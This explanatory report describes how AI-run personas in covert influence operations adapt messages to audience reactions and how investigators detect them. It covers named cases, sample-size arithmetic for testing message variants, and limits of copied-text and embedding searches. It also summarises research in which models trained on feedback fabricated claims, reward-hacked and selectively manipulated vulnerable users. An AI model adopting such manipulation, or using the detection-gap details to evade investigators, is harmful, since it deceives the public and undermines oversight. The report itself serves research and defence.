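# AI personas that adapt to their audience, and how to detect influence operations that use them

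## What an adaptive AI persona is and what an investigator must establish

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. On social media, the operator (the person or organisation in control) usually works through personas. A persona is an invented identity, with a biography, opinions and a writing style, that the operator presents as a real person. An adaptive persona is run by an AI model and changes its messages according to how people respond, for instance by answering a stranger's objection to one of its posts.

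Covert campaigns using fake accounts are common and predate adaptive AI personas. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has reported on them since 2017. It has traced networks to 81 countries, and its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) attributes 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. Meta removes them for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or who controls them. The rule is about conduct rather than content, so a group of accounts posing as local residents breaks it even if their posts are true.

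Meta could identify generative AI in every such network in that report, though sometimes only in a profile photo. So an investigator now learns almost nothing from the fact that an operation used AI. An account with an AI-generated profile photo may still post the same sentence every morning rather than adapt to its audience.

### Scripted bots, human-run personas and AI-run personas

A scripted bot is a program that publishes prewritten text on a schedule or when a keyword appears. It costs almost nothing to run and cannot follow a conversation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes older operations as relying on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. These operations aimed to inflate engagement (reactions to a post, such as views, likes, shares and replies) so that a platform's ranking system would show the message to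 more people, but the repetition also revealed the accounts as bots.

People can run personas too, and the best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 US election. A person can adapt to an audience by arguing, remembering earlier exchanges and dropping slogans that fail, but every persona takes staff time. Schroeder and colleagues use the agency's Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, to illustrate the limits that human labour places on cost, pace and experimentation.

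An AI-run persona with memory removes much of that labour. A language model writes the messages, while the software around it stores notes on the persona's biography and past exchanges and gives them to the model before it writes each new message. A model connected to both memory and tools, such as tools for reading replies and publishing posts, can carry out a series of actions by itself and is called an agent.

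Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude read roughly 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. Their shared agent platform kept long-term memory files, so the agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session, though a committee still approved content. This operation impersonated a real man, whereas a commercial network that Anthropic first reported in 2025 used invented people, but the two worked in much the same way.

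From the outside, such an account looks much more like a human-run persona than a scripted bot. A fluent, relevant reply is no longer decent evidence that a person wrote it.

The choice of model also affects what an investigator can see. Anthropic could examine what the operators asked of Claude because Claude ran on Anthropic's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't see how it is used. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* that groups in China, Iran and Israel built their agents on Chinese open-weight models. In those cases, the developer may have no records to hand over.

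### Malicious AI swarms

Much of the current discussion borrows its vocabulary from Schroeder and colleagues, whose article appeared in *Science* in January 2026. A malicious AI swarm, as they define it, is a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

1. It maintains lasting identities and memory.
2. It coordinates toward shared objectives while its tone and content vary.
3. It adapts in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to what people say.
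4. It needs minimal human oversight.
5. It can deploy across platforms.

The definition is demanding because all five conditions must hold. It is also loose in places. It sets no threshold for "minimal" oversight, and its last condition concerns what the system can do, so an operation visible on only one platform might still qualify. A bigger difficulty for an investigator is that the definition describes the operator's system. Posts can suggest that accounts share an aim or remember past conversations, but they reveal very little about how many people run the agents.

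The authors say they distinguish documented trends from projections, but that distinction is easily lost in quotation. They treat some things as already happening, including deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Their more alarming claims are conditional. They write that swarms "may become increasingly self-optimizing" and describe the pathways of harm to democracy as "conditional claims that may materialize". Publicity for the article was less careful. In UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy*, Schroeder says in the present tense that swarms "probe audiences with many variants, measure responses, and amplify the winners", although his co-author Jonas Kunst says on the same page, "We're not predicting outcomes". The article does not claim that a full swarm was at work in any particular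 election, so it cannot be cited as proof that one was.

Evidence from later in 2026 closes part of the gap. In August, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen agentic AI "deployed extensively at scale by threat actors". In the New York Times investigation from September that The Jerusalem Post summarised, US officials described agents handling every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. A fuller version of the Times story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), calls these campaigns crude. It describes agents that commented on other people's posts, but not agents that changed their message after seeing how those comments fared, so the third condition is only partly met.

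### Degrees of adaptation

"Adaptive" covers a range of behaviour. To illustrate, suppose a city plans to expand its port and 10,000 accounts discuss the plan. One operator who wants the expansion approved runs 100 of these accounts as AI personas. The other 9,900 belong to real people and honest organisations. The table lists the degrees to which an account might adapt and what an investigator would have to observe to establish each one.

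| Step | What the account does | Observation that places it there |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Repeats the same words | Long identical passages, on different dates or from different accounts |
| Varied text | Puts one prepared message into many wordings | Wording differs while claims and hashtags recur, and the substance stays put whatever anyone answers |
| Replies in context | Answers the particular post in front of it | The reply takes up a detail its writer could not have had beforehand; where there is memory, a detail from an earlier exchange |
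| Revision from engagement figures | Drops messages that draw little reaction and builds on those that draw more | Over several rounds the content follows the account's own figures, and comparable accounts do not shift the same way; or the operator's code or logs show the figures feeding into new text |
| Behaviour learned by training | Writes with a model that its operator has retrained on past reactions | Training records, or the altered model itself |

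Only the last three steps make a persona adaptive. Varied text is easy to mistake for adaptation because it looks lively. In a Kenyan case that Anthropic disrupted, one person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to pass as spontaneous public comment, many of which praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator chose the message before Claude wrote any tweets and did not base it on readers' reactions.

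Replies in context are well documented. Meta removed an Israel-based influence-for-hire network of 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, part of which used AI to mass-produce comments that suited the posts they appeared under. Meta does not report that the network adjusted later comments according to how earlier ones had performed. The cloned Telegram account belongs on the same step, although a running conversation with a named contact is a richer form of reply in context than a one-line comment.

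Investigators can easily mistake the tracking of engagement figures for evidence that an operation revises its messages in response to them. An operation has to measure reactions to learn from them, but measurement alone does not show that it has learned. An Istanbul-based company used Claude to build a platform for election manipulation in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X and dashboards that tracked the likes and views they generated. Anthropic does not report that any person or program rewrote messages in response to those figures, and the dashboards also let users set how many artificial views a target should receive.

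Timing can mislead as well. Suppose the port personas switch from talking about jobs to talking about safety just after their posts on jobs have done badly. If a crane collapsed that week, many residents probably changed the subject too. This is why the table calls for several rounds and a comparison with similar accounts. Even a convincing pattern doesn't show whether a person or an automatic loop made the revisions, because an employee who reads the figures each morning and edits the instructions would leave much the same trace.

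Learned behaviour would usually come from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs that earned a high score become more likely. Schroeder and colleagues write that such agents "could run thousands of experiments per hour", but this is a possibility rather than an observation. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and does not report a model retrained on audience reactions in any of them. Investigators cannot distinguish learned behaviour from the step before it using posts alone, so those who have only posts should claim the earlier step.

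### Five separate findings

Placing an account on that scale answers only one question about it. An investigation may need to establish up to five things: that the account is automated, that it is coordinated with others, that it hides its sponsor, that it adapts, and that it has an effect. Evidence for one does not establish the others. Honest participants in the port debate can show some of these traits without being influence operations. A harbour feed that posts ship arrivals is automated, dockworkers who paste in their union's statement are coordinated, and a campaign group that tries three slogans and keeps the popular one is adapting.

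**Automation.** IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, acknowledges that AI agents controlled about 1,000 of its social media accounts. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. US officials called the activity an influence campaign. Co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times, in remarks The Jerusalem Post repeats, that it was defensive research into how people could misuse weakly safeguarded models. Both sides agree that the accounts were automated, so further proof of automation would not show what the accounts were for or whether a client was paying.

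An operation may also automate only part of its work. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed 35 accounts posing as ordinary Americans, with a combined following of about 79,400, and that the operators had used AI to make some of the content. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* describes what looks like the same network, with nearly 80,000 followers, but cites unnamed officials who say agents generated the accounts themselves. The officials may well know more than Meta published, but AI-made memes and AI-run accounts are different findings, and so far a named organisation has reported only the first.

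Schroeder and colleagues concede that malicious **coordination** is difficult to tell from genuine grassroots activity, which often comes in bursts. Coordination does not imply machines either, since the Internet Research Agency paid people to run its accounts.

**A hidden sponsor.** The operator and the sponsor can be different parties, and finding one may not reveal the other. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites carried 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, typically favourable to its government, but Anthropic could not confirm which customers had commissioned the work and found no evidence that any government directed it. Concealment also doesn't require a crowd of fake citizens. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) covers two operations that worked through false-front journalists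 and a think tank. A nickname is weak evidence of a hidden sponsor, because a port resident who posts under one may only want to keep their identity from the neighbours.

Adaptation is a technique, and finding that a persona uses it does not establish whether the persona is honest. The finding is mainly useful to an investigator because it indicates which detection methods are likely to fail.

**Effect.** Follower and view counts are the figures most often offered as proof of influence, but they are poor proof. The Iran-linked network had 79,400 followers, yet a Meta spokesperson told Axios that its engagement was "meaningful but limited", and all its requests to politicians and news outlets for joint projects failed. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest authentic reach came through state media outlets, including FM radio,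 so more sophisticated operations don't necessarily reach more people. Even authentic engagement shows only that people reacted. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that whether campaigns of this kind move public opinion remains in question.

How many of the five an investigator must establish depends on the decision. Under its rule, Meta must show coordination and false identities to remove a network, but not that software ran it or that anyone believed it. A newspaper that prints the headline "AI bots swayed the port vote for a secret backer" asserts automation, coordination, a hidden sponsor and an effect, and needs separate evidence for each.

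### Precision, recall and base rate

Any method for finding the 100 port personas will miss some of them and wrongly flag some real people. Recall is the share of fake accounts that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. Both depend on the method, but precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all examined accounts that are fake. In the port debate, the base rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%.

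Suppose the investigator uses a classifier, a program that assigns an account or post to a category such as automated or human. It catches 90 of the 100 personas and wrongly flags 5% of the honest accounts. That sounds like a good tool. But 5% of 9,900 is 495, so the list of suspects has 585 names on it, and

precision = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%, while recall = 90 / 100 = 90%.

Roughly five of every six flagged accounts belong to real people or honest organisations. If 5,000 of the 10,000 accounts in a discussion were fake, the same classifier would flag 4,500 of them and 250 honest ones, raising its precision to about 95%. A vendor who tested a tool on a half-fake sample could therefore truthfully advertise 95% precision to a client for whom only about one in six flagged accounts will be fake.

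In the port example, the investigator also knows that there are exactly 100 personas to find, which an investigator wouldn't know in a real case. Investigators can still estimate precision fairly well by checking a sample of flagged accounts by hand, provided the checkers can tell a persona from a person. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires knowing how many personas nobody flagged.

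## How a persona adjusts its messages to people's reactions

An adaptive persona runs on a repeating cycle. The software around the model collects new data, such as replies and view counts, and adds it to the persona's records. The model then chooses either to write and publish a message or to do nothing. The software later measures any reaction, and the model or a person revises the plan for the next round.

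One of the 100 port personas is a supposed retired crane driver who posts that the expansion will bring jobs. A resident replies that the last expansion mostly hired people from out of town. The software stores her reply, and the model answers it with a claim about local hiring. This exchange is only a reply in context. Revision from engagement figures would occur if the persona switched from jobs to safety because its posts about jobs kept drawing fewer replies.

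*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the whole cycle on a social network with up to 100,000 agents. A hidden manager agent reads summaries of how the campaign is going and sends guidance to the operator's accounts, which do the posting. The simulation distinguishes between a post existing, appearing in someone's feed, being encountered by that person and changing their mind, since each can happen without the next. The simulated residents changed their beliefs according to a rule set by the researchers, who acknowledge that the results therefore do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

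### What memory adds over several weeks

A persona that mentioned a daughter in the first week can use its stored notes to answer sensibly when a resident asks about her in the fifth.

Notes also let results accumulate. If a persona's posts get 40 views each, after ten posts it has evidence from 400 views, while a persona without memory starts from nothing every time. Bad conclusions accumulate too. If a note records that safety posts do well because a few happened to do well one afternoon, the model will read that note before writing every later message.

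An agent with memory can revise its messages in response to reactions, but it won't necessarily do so. The more than two million participants in the social network Moltbook are all AI agents with memory. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that these agents largely ignored feedback from the community and barely adapted to the agents they interacted with. What an agent wrote seemed to depend on its underlying model or its initial instructions. However, *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, reports that they responded strongly to social rewards. After receiving many upvotes, they posted more, and their content drifted away from their stated personas.

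These findings conflict less than they seem to. An agent can post more, or drift from its persona, without moving towards whatever earned it upvotes. Moltbook's agents also had no common campaign, so personas might behave quite differently if their operator gave them a rule for using engagement figures. Investigators would still need separate evidence that a persona learns from results, even after showing that it remembers people.

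### Replying, choosing and training

A persona can adapt through three mechanisms, and they need very different amounts of data.

The simplest way for a persona to adjust is to reply in context, which requires only a single message and no statistics. Even this can change what a persona says. Olejnik (2025) found in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that small models produced more extreme content when answering a counter-argument, although nobody had trained them on reactions.

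An operator can also publish several versions of a message and keep the ones that do best. An A/B test does this by showing two versions to comparable groups and counting the reactions. A bandit algorithm does it continuously, using the better-performing version more often while still occasionally trying the others. Both methods change which messages are used without changing the model that writes them.

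Training on audience feedback changes the model, so what it learns can carry over into messages about subjects the operator never tested. Training usually needs more data than other ways of adapting messages, and a model the operator can retrain, such as an open-weight one.

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared replying to what a person says with choosing among techniques, in a study of exercise rather than politics. For four weeks, 54 people described their situation each day and received a message encouraging them to be active. The software picked one of five methods at random each time. Two methods used fixed templates, selected either at random or by a bandit algorithm. In the other three, a language model wrote the message based on the person's latest input, that input plus earlier exchanges, or a technique selected by a bandit.

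Participants found the model-written messages substantially more helpful than the templates. Adding the bandit to the model did not improve the results further. The version with a history of earlier exchanges had the highest average rating, 3.89 out of 5, but the three model-written versions did not differ significantly. Interviews suggested that participants mainly valued a message that acknowledged what they had just written.

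This was a small study of mostly young university members, and a helpful message is not necessarily persuasive. Still, the study suggests that a persona may get much of its appeal from replying well, without learning anything from its figures. An investigator should therefore not assume that an engaging persona has a sophisticated testing system behind it.

### How many views it takes to compare two messages

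Suppose the port operator wants to know whether to argue from jobs or from safety. Jobs posts draw replies from 2% of viewers and safety posts from 3%, but the operator doesn't know this and has to find out by counting. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. Under that standard, the operator would see a difference that isn't there in 5% of tests and would detect a real difference of this size in 80% of them. The number of views that each framing needs is roughly

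(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the reply counts vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap between the two rates.

If one account gets 40 views of each framing, it will receive an average of 0.8 replies to the jobs posts and 1.2 to the safety posts. The safety posts would get more replies in only about 46% of such trials. The two would tie in 30%, and the jobs posts would get more in 24%. A persona that changed its message on this evidence would mostly be responding to noise.

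If all 100 accounts pool their results, the operator has 4,000 views of each framing and can expect about 80 replies to one and 120 to the other, which is enough to tell which framing draws more replies. Pooling therefore gives an operator with many small accounts an advantage over someone running only one, even if each account seems to have too small an audience to learn anything from.

The calculation is a best case because it treats every view as independent. In practice, all viewers of a post in a lively thread are more likely to reply. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of views per post and ρ is the correlation between views of the same post. With 40 views per post and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95, and each framing needs about 11,300 views. The 100 accounts would need about three rounds of posts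 instead of one.

Smaller differences take many more views to detect. To tell 2% from 2.2%, the operator would need about 81,000 views of each framing, even without the correction. Testing more versions also takes more views. Hofer and colleagues limited their study to four motivational techniques because each additional one would have substantially increased the data the bandit needed.

### Whether pooling makes accounts change together

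If 100 accounts learn from the same table of results, they may all switch from posting about jobs to posting about safety in the same week. An investigator could look for that simultaneous switch even when no two posts have a sentence in common. But the accounts won't necessarily switch together. Schroeder and colleagues imagine agents that adapt locally and synchronise with a central node only occasionally, and accounts that share a finding can still act on it at different times.

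*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test so far. It simulated a network of 50 agents, in which 10 promoted a political candidate and a hashtag and 40 played ordinary users. In the first condition, the campaign agents shared a goal but did not know who their teammates were, and in another they did. In the most organised condition, they also received summaries of everyone's performance every five steps and proposed strategies, which a further agent combined into a shared list of five. The researchers ran each condition three times.

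| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Shared results and strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Similarity of what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The campaign agents became more alike, more so in what they re-shared than in what they wrote. Their posts were already very similar when they shared only a goal, so pooling results could add little to that similarity. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of pooling, because the agents that received shared results also received a shared strategy. The measures also don't show whether accounts switched subject together after a particular result, which would be the most useful finding for an investigator. All the agents ran on one model, and an operation that mixed several models might look less uniform.

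Orlando and colleagues also noticed that agents copied one another even without pooled figures. One agent that knew which accounts were its teammates explained that it was repeating a message because a similar one had already gained engagement. Real campaigners also repeat messages that have done well, so when several accounts move towards a popular argument, this is weak evidence that they share a controller. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, lists adaptation to feedback among the properties that researchers do not yet have a way to measure.

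### What models learn when an audience is the judge

Early work showed that a feedback loop can change content without any training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes an agent tasked with raising engagement on Twitter. When the agent could reread its earlier tweets and improve on them, it made them more controversial, and toxicity rose along with engagement.

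El and Zou (2025) went further in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on an audience's reactions. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the majority's choices. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained them to predict the audience's stated reasons. They then tested the models on new material and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems.

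The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of comparisons with its untrained version.

| Task and model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
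| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen, from 1.66% to 4.79% of social media posts, so most posts remained accurate. Llama became both more popular and more accurate on the same task. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Overall, the problems increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

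These audiences were simulated. The one test on people covered only sales text, and participants preferred the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. El and Zou did not run the same test on the campaign statements or social media posts, which more closely resemble the messages of an influence operation.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that rewarding a model for actual persuasion, rather than popularity, did not make its arguments more honest. They used records of 1,221 historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror, who stated the probability of voting to convict after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

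When a juror started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the count of fabricated claims is fairly reliable.

Wei and colleagues found that misrepresentation, false information and direct pressure on the juror were among the tactics associated with the largest changes in belief, but so were some legitimate tactics, including logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between legitimate and illegitimate tactics, so training strengthened whatever worked and was easy to find. As training went on, the model also became worse at identifying its own inventions as false, so its false claims were not always deliberate. Combining guidance, honest examples and penalties for misconduct improved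 the balance between persuasion and honesty, but a covert operator may have little reason to add the penalties.

### Why content changes when nobody asked for it

This kind of training rewards an outcome, such as a click or a heart, and the model has to find features of the text that correlate with it. Some of those features will be unrelated to what the operator wanted.

In the clearest example, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, which are hearts that real users can attach to a reply (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They tested three versions on at least a million prompts each. The version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the version with a heavy weight received 28% more.

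The chatbot also said "bye" more often, though nobody had asked it to. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the heavily weighted version, which sometimes said it on every turn. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one, and the chatbot learned this association in training. Its tone also became more cheerful, while a separate measure of helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the heavily weighted one.

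The same could happen to the port personas. If the posts that draw the most replies happen to blame a particular neighbourhood for holding the city back, a model that learns from replies may start blaming that neighbourhood more often, even though the operator only wanted support for the port. An investigator who sees the personas turn nasty therefore can't conclude that someone ordered it. The operator is still responsible for running them, but a finding about intent needs other evidence, such as instructions or internal messages.

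The change may also appear only with certain people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either. If a real persona behaved this way, a few ordinary test conversations could easily miss it.

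### Why engagement is a poor stand-in for persuasion

An operator wants people to support the port, but usually sees only whether they reacted. Someone who replies may be agreeing, arguing or joking, and people who change their minds may not react at all.

In the pooled test, safety posts drew 120 replies and jobs posts drew 80. If 90 of the safety replies and 20 of the jobs replies came from angry opponents, safety would have only 30 replies that weren't hostile, against 60 for jobs. A system that counts replies would still choose safety, the framing that annoyed more people. Reading the replies would catch this mistake, but it wouldn't reveal what most viewers thought, because they didn't reply.

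Companies with far better data face a similar problem. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to suggest the kind of wording that drew clicks in past ads. Advertisers usually want sales, but purchases were too rare and noisy to train on, so the researchers used clicks. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers and about 640,000 versions of ad text, the trained model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, compared with a model that imitated good ads. This is solid evidence that training on past reactions can produce more engaging text for real audiences. Showing that the ads changed anyone's opinion would take experiments that measure beliefs directly. The researchers also trained the model only once, on old data, and advertisers chose which suggestions to run, so the test doesn't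 show live adaptation.

### Could a swarm run millions of tests?

Schroeder and colleagues write that, with "sufficient signals", swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed. A model can write the versions fast enough, but it is difficult to find enough people to react to them.

A comparison like the port operator's needs about 7,600 views, 3,800 for each version, so a million comparisons would need 7.6 billion. Even a thousand comparisons an hour, the low end of the paper's projected hourly rate, would need 7.6 million views an hour. The Iran-linked network that Meta removed had roughly 79,400 followers. If each follower saw one post, the network would have enough views for about ten comparisons.

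Improvements are even harder to detect when reactions are rare. Hearts appeared on about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies, and even with a million prompts in each group, Han and colleagues' 9.7% improvement only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.034). By the formula above, a test with 80% power to detect that improvement would need about 1.7 million prompts per group, and few covert operators will have a large enough audience for that.

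Platform data can also mislead an operator, no matter how many views it covers. Jiang and colleagues built their training data from ads that differed only in their text, and they assigned advertisers to the two models at random. An outside operator who publishes ordinary posts doesn't choose who sees them. If the platform happens to show posts about safety to people who comment on everything, the safety message will look more effective than it is, and a larger sample will only make the operator more confident in the wrong answer. News events and other fake accounts also distort the figures.

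The projection may still be partly right, for three reasons. An operator doesn't need a scientist's standard of proof, because a day with the wrong slogan does the operator little harm, and a bandit algorithm can benefit from weak evidence. Large differences also take little data to detect. Telling 2% from 6%, for example, takes only about 370 views of each version. Finally, the wording of a reply can contain information that a count leaves out. In El and Zou's experiments, models that also learned from the audience's reasons did slightly better on average than models that learned only from its choices.

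Predictions can also replace some of the views. *LOLA* (2024), which used headline tests from the publisher Upworthy, found that simply prompting a model could not replace live experiments. A model trained on earlier results was more useful because its predictions could serve as starting evidence. For example, a predicted click rate of 1% might count as 100 views with one click. Live results then correct the prediction, so the operator still needs some real views, but fewer.

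An operator could also run the tests on simulated people, as El and Zou did. Running millions of tests would then mainly require computing power, but they would measure the simulated audience's preferences, which the port's real residents may not share. On present evidence, it is implausible that a swarm with an audience of tens of thousands could reach millions of reliable conclusions about real people. A network that pools its results to find a few large differences is much more realistic, and it would need nothing more advanced than a shared spreadsheet.

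## Searching for copied text and what that search misses

Investigators usually look for copied text first, because the search takes little effort and needs only the posts. Two strangers rarely write the same long sentence by chance, so if two accounts post identical long sentences, they probably took them from the same source. That source could be an operator's script, but it could also be a petition or a newspaper headline.

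### From a pile of posts to groups of near-copies

The search has six steps:

1. Collect the posts with their authors and times. Include people nobody suspects, to see how much repetition is normal in the debate.
2. Normalise the text by putting it in lower case and stripping out links, user names, emojis and punctuation, so that trivial edits don't hide a match.
3. Break each post into overlapping sequences of, say, three words.
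4. For every two posts by different accounts, compute how far their sequences overlap.
5. Group the posts whose overlap exceeds a chosen cutoff.
6. Read the groups and look for innocent explanations.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two posts,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of sequences that appear in both posts divided by the number that appear in at least one.

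Suppose an opponent of the port expansion posts "The new port will destroy local fishing jobs". Its eight words make six three-word sequences, from "the new port" to "local fishing jobs". The table compares the post with three others.

| Other post | Sequences in both | Sequences in at least one | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new port will destroy local fishing jobs soon | 6 | 7 | 0.86 |
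| The new port will wreck local fishing jobs | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| My uncle fishes here and the port finishes him | 0 | 13 | 0 |

Adding "soon" at the end creates only one new sequence. Changing "destroy" to "wreck" lowers the score much more, to 0.33, because "destroy" appears in three of the six sequences, yet any reader would still call the post a copy. The post about the uncle scores zero, although it makes the same point as the original. Counting single words instead would raise its score to 0.13, but only because both posts contain "the" and "port", as do many other posts in the debate.

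The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of posts, but a computer can handle the almost 50 million pairs in a set of 10,000. Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking information manipulation*, timed several ways of comparing text for VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign information manipulation. The fastest method counts the character changes needed to turn one post into another. It compared 1,000 messages in under three minutes on a single processor core, so 10,000 would take about four and a half hours. VIGINUM's *D3lta*, an open-source library based on this work, also runs on an ordinary processor.

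Cleaning the data can remove most of it. Richard and colleagues studied tweets from a network that Twitter had removed for amplifying the Venezuelan government's messages. They dropped retweets and anything under 30 letters, which left 21,071 of 67,684 tweets. These rules are sensible because a retweet openly shows its source and many people will independently write a short phrase like "no to the port". But this search would miss almost all of an operation that works mainly through retweets and two-word replies.

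Reading the groups by hand takes the most time, but an investigator can't skip it, because people also share text for innocent reasons. Dockworkers who paste in their union's statement will form a perfect cluster. Journalists reuse text too. *Rewrite the News* (2026) found reused material in 52% of one news agency's articles, most of it reworded or assembled from several sources. The investigator should look for a public original, such as a press release, and check whether the accounts credit it. If accounts that claim to be unconnected share a distinctive sentence with no public original, an innocent explanation is harder to find.

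### Comparing meaning instead of words

Embeddings can connect the post about the uncle with the post about fishing jobs. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for each post, and the model is trained so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Software then treats the lists as vectors and compares their directions, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

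Richard and colleagues compared posts by both their meaning and the share of characters that differ. Their method labels two posts a copy if no more than 31% of the characters differ. If more than that differ but the meanings are close, it labels them a rewording, or a translation when the languages differ. The test set had 12,000 pairs of short texts. ChatGPT or the translation tool DeepL produced the variations in 9,000 of them. Comparison by meaning separated related from unrelated pairs with 99.2% precision and recall.

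Those figures would not hold in a real debate, because three quarters of the test pairs were true matches. Among 10,000 posts about the port, nearly all of the 50 million pairs would be unrelated. If 1% of them matched by mistake, the investigator would get about 500,000 false matches.

For the Venezuelan network, Richard and colleagues therefore lowered the maximum distance in meaning for a match from 0.33 to 0.2, on a scale of 0 to 1, accepting that they would miss some true matches. They still found 9,381 copied tweets, 1,047 rewordings and 7,887 translations, from 177 of the 239 accounts left after cleaning. The matches also split the network into two groups. One group of 17 accounts defended a businessman linked to Venezuela's government in several languages. The other 152 accounts copied and reworded messages about drinks brands, a television series and Mexican politicians.

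This is good evidence that the method can map a network once someone has found it, but weaker evidence that it can find one. Twitter had already removed every account in the data, so there were no honest users to flag by mistake. Richard and colleagues also kept the 0.2 cutoff partly because it recovered all the groups that an earlier study had identified, and an investigator with a new case has no earlier results to check against.

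The larger problem is that real people hold opinions in common. A resident who writes "this harbour plan will finish off our fishermen" means the same thing as the original post, and a good embedding will match the two. The match is correct, but it isn't evidence that anyone controls both accounts.

The cutoff determines how many of these residents end up on the list. The table uses invented results for the 100 port personas and 9,900 honest accounts.

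| Minimum similarity for a match | Personas flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.85 | 60 | 140 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 90 | 900 | 9% | 90% |

An investigator who only wants leads might choose a threshold of 0.85 and read 200 timelines. Even at 0.90, two in five flagged accounts are honest, so this evidence alone doesn't justify publishing the names or removing the accounts.

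A cutoff from one tool may be wrong for another. On VIGINUM's test pairs, the best cutoff was a maximum distance of 0.33 with the embedding model Richard and colleagues chose and 0.2 with one from OpenAI. It is safer for investigators to run the model they plan to use on an older local debate that was probably honest and see how many posts match.

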